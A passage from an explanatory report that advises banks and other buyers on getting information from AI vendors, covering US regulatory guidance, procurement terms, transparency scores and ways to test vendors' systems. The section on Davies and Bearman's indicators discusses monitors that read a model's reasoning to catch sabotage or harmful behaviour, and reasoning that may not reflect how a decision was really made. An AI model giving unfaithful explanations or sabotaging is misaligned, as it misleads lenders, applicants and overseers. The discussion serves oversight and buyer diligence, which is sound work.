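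A bank can cite this guidance when it questions a vendor, but the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own). Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

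In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed part of this gap with a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI under the name "Super Intelligence". According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework's considerations include whether a bank keeps records that would let it reconstruct significant AI actions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations and mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

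Examiners' questions may give a bank more leverage with its vendor than either document. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks about AI in lending, their oversight of vendors and their plans for failures. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. A bank that cannot get logs from its vendor will struggle to answer these questions.

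The federal government's purchasing terms are a useful model for other buyers. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office tells agencies that buy language models to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a standard description of the model, system or data. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The executive order behind the memo tells them to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, so a private company that requests weights is asking for more than the government usually does.

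Hospitals have had a more detailed list. A federal rule requires developers of certified health-record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, including the intended patients, the people excluded from the training data, the use of race and other characteristics as inputs, and any testing at outside institutions. The health department proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, so a hospital should check whether it still applies. Hospitals can also use the list as questions for a vendor. If they had done so with Epic's first sepsis model, they would have asked whether anyone outside the company had tested it.

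### How much developers publish

Public documents about large models have become less informative overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a study led from Stanford, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators on data and monitoring and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

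But some companies did become less transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Among the six developers in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

Training data remain one of the weakest areas of disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* separately scores what developers disclose about how they acquire data and what the data contain, and companies tend to do badly on both. In the first edition, developers already disclosed little about copyright, licences and personal information. Yet overall scores range from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so a vendor that claims no developer could reveal more is wrong. A high score leaves the buyer with fewer facts to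 negotiate for, but it doesn't mean that the model is accurate or its explanations faithful.

Buyers who rely on an AI system's written reasoning can ask vendors for five indicators that Davies and Bearman propose developers publish regularly. They chose these from 21 candidates by scoring each on criteria such as how informative it was and whether outsiders could verify it. The indicators are meant to help people detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems, so some are more useful than others to a lender that uses the reasoning to explain loan refusals.

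| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Value to a buyer who uses the reasoning as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Original reasoning for qualified outsiders, and enough about the model's design to check whether it still needs written reasoning | High, if an outsider can check the buyer's cases |
| Naturalness | Average readability on a scale from 0 to 4 | Some, since staff must be able to follow the text |
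| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Highest |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Low for explaining a refusal |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Low to moderate |

Davies and Bearman checked the latest system cards and recent research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies got full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. A partial mark usually means the company used only one method or subject area, published the result in a research paper rather than a system card, or provided summaries instead of the original data. The audit counts research papers, so Google gets partial credit for faithfulness even though its safety reports do not systematically include faithfulness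 tests.

The only indicator with full marks is therefore of limited use to a lender. A monitor may catch more sabotage when it can read a model's reasoning, but that reasoning may still omit an applicant's religion when religion affects the loan decision.

A buyer should focus mainly on faithfulness and ask which tests produced the score. Davies and Bearman want developers to combine hint tests with tests that alter the reasoning and tests that reword it, because each detects a different failure. They also want results from before and after the later stages of training, which can make the reasoning less faithful. A lender should then ask for the same tests on loan files.

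Access comes next, because outsiders cannot reproduce the other scores without the original text. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified parties such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. An ordinary customer would have to rely on one of these parties to examine the cases it cares about.

### Vendors' objections and some answers

Vendors have good reasons to keep some information secret. A credit agency may have spent years choosing its inputs, and xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its data sources. California replies that its law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. A buyer can likewise ask the vendor which items are secret and why. The target variable and the age of the data will rarely qualify as secret.

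When information a buyer asks for really is secret, an independent reviewer can often examine it, as authorities and courts do in EU disputes over refused credit. A contract could let an auditor confirm, for example, that the model does not use postcodes, without revealing what it does use.

Disclosing training data can also expose a developer to copyright claims. Popular AI describes how a summary of the data could give an illustrator a dataset and a collection period to investigate. Most buyers need to know whether they could face a claim themselves. A vendor's promise to pay for any such claim addresses that better than a list of every work in the data, which most buyers do not need.

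Secrecy can harm buyers too. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers and two non-profit organisations warn that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination. Contamination means that the test questions were in the training data, so the advertised scores may be too high. Buyers can avoid relying on those scores by testing the model on their own recent, unpublished cases.

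Rivals need a large number of examples to copy a model, so the risk of copying is a strong reason not to give every customer unlimited access to the model's original reasoning. It is a much weaker reason not to show an auditor the reasoning behind 200 disputed refusals.

The security objection is strongest for weights, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the vendor's safeguards. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has said it would generally try to share details of a model's design with outside evaluators if those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of a high risk of leaks. An auditor can reduce that risk by working on the vendor's premises and taking away only the results.

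Paired-input tests require no disclosure, so a vendor that refuses to disclose how its system works cannot cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse testing too. It may have other reasons, such as cost, which the buyer can offer to pay.

Audits also have weaknesses. The vendor may have chosen and paid the auditor, or the audit may cover an old version of the system or a different kind of customer. A certificate is therefore of little use to a buyer without the auditor's questions, sample and results.

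### Buyers with little bargaining power

A credit union with 20 employees cannot make a large AI company rewrite its contract, but it can save every input, output, date and stated model version in its own system. Before choosing a product, it can read the public summaries and send the same short list of questions to several vendors. Their answers will be easier to compare than their brochures, and a vendor's refusal to name the target variable is a good reason to prefer a competitor.

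A small buyer can also detect many unannounced changes to the system. Suppose it keeps 200 old applications, with the names removed, and submits them every month. If about four decisions normally differ between runs because of random variation, 15 different decisions in one month would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The buyer could then ask the vendor what had changed, and have staff check new decisions by hand until it gets an answer.

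Small firms can share costs through a trade association, which could commission one audit of a product that many members use or negotiate standard terms for all members. Each firm would still need to run some tests of its own, because customers and settings differ from firm to firm.

The lender may achieve more by choosing a different kind of product than by negotiating. With a readable scoring model, it can see how the points add up, though it still needs to know what the model predicts. If the lender needs a language model to process documents, it can run an open-weight model itself or have a hosting company run one. It can then store the original reasoning and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for security and maintenance.

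If the buyer can't afford any of this, it can restrict what the system does. For instance, a language model could extract income and debt figures from documents, and staff could check them against the originals. A simple published rule would then determine whether the loan is approved. The lender could explain a refusal using the figures and the rule, even if the vendor had told it nothing about the model.
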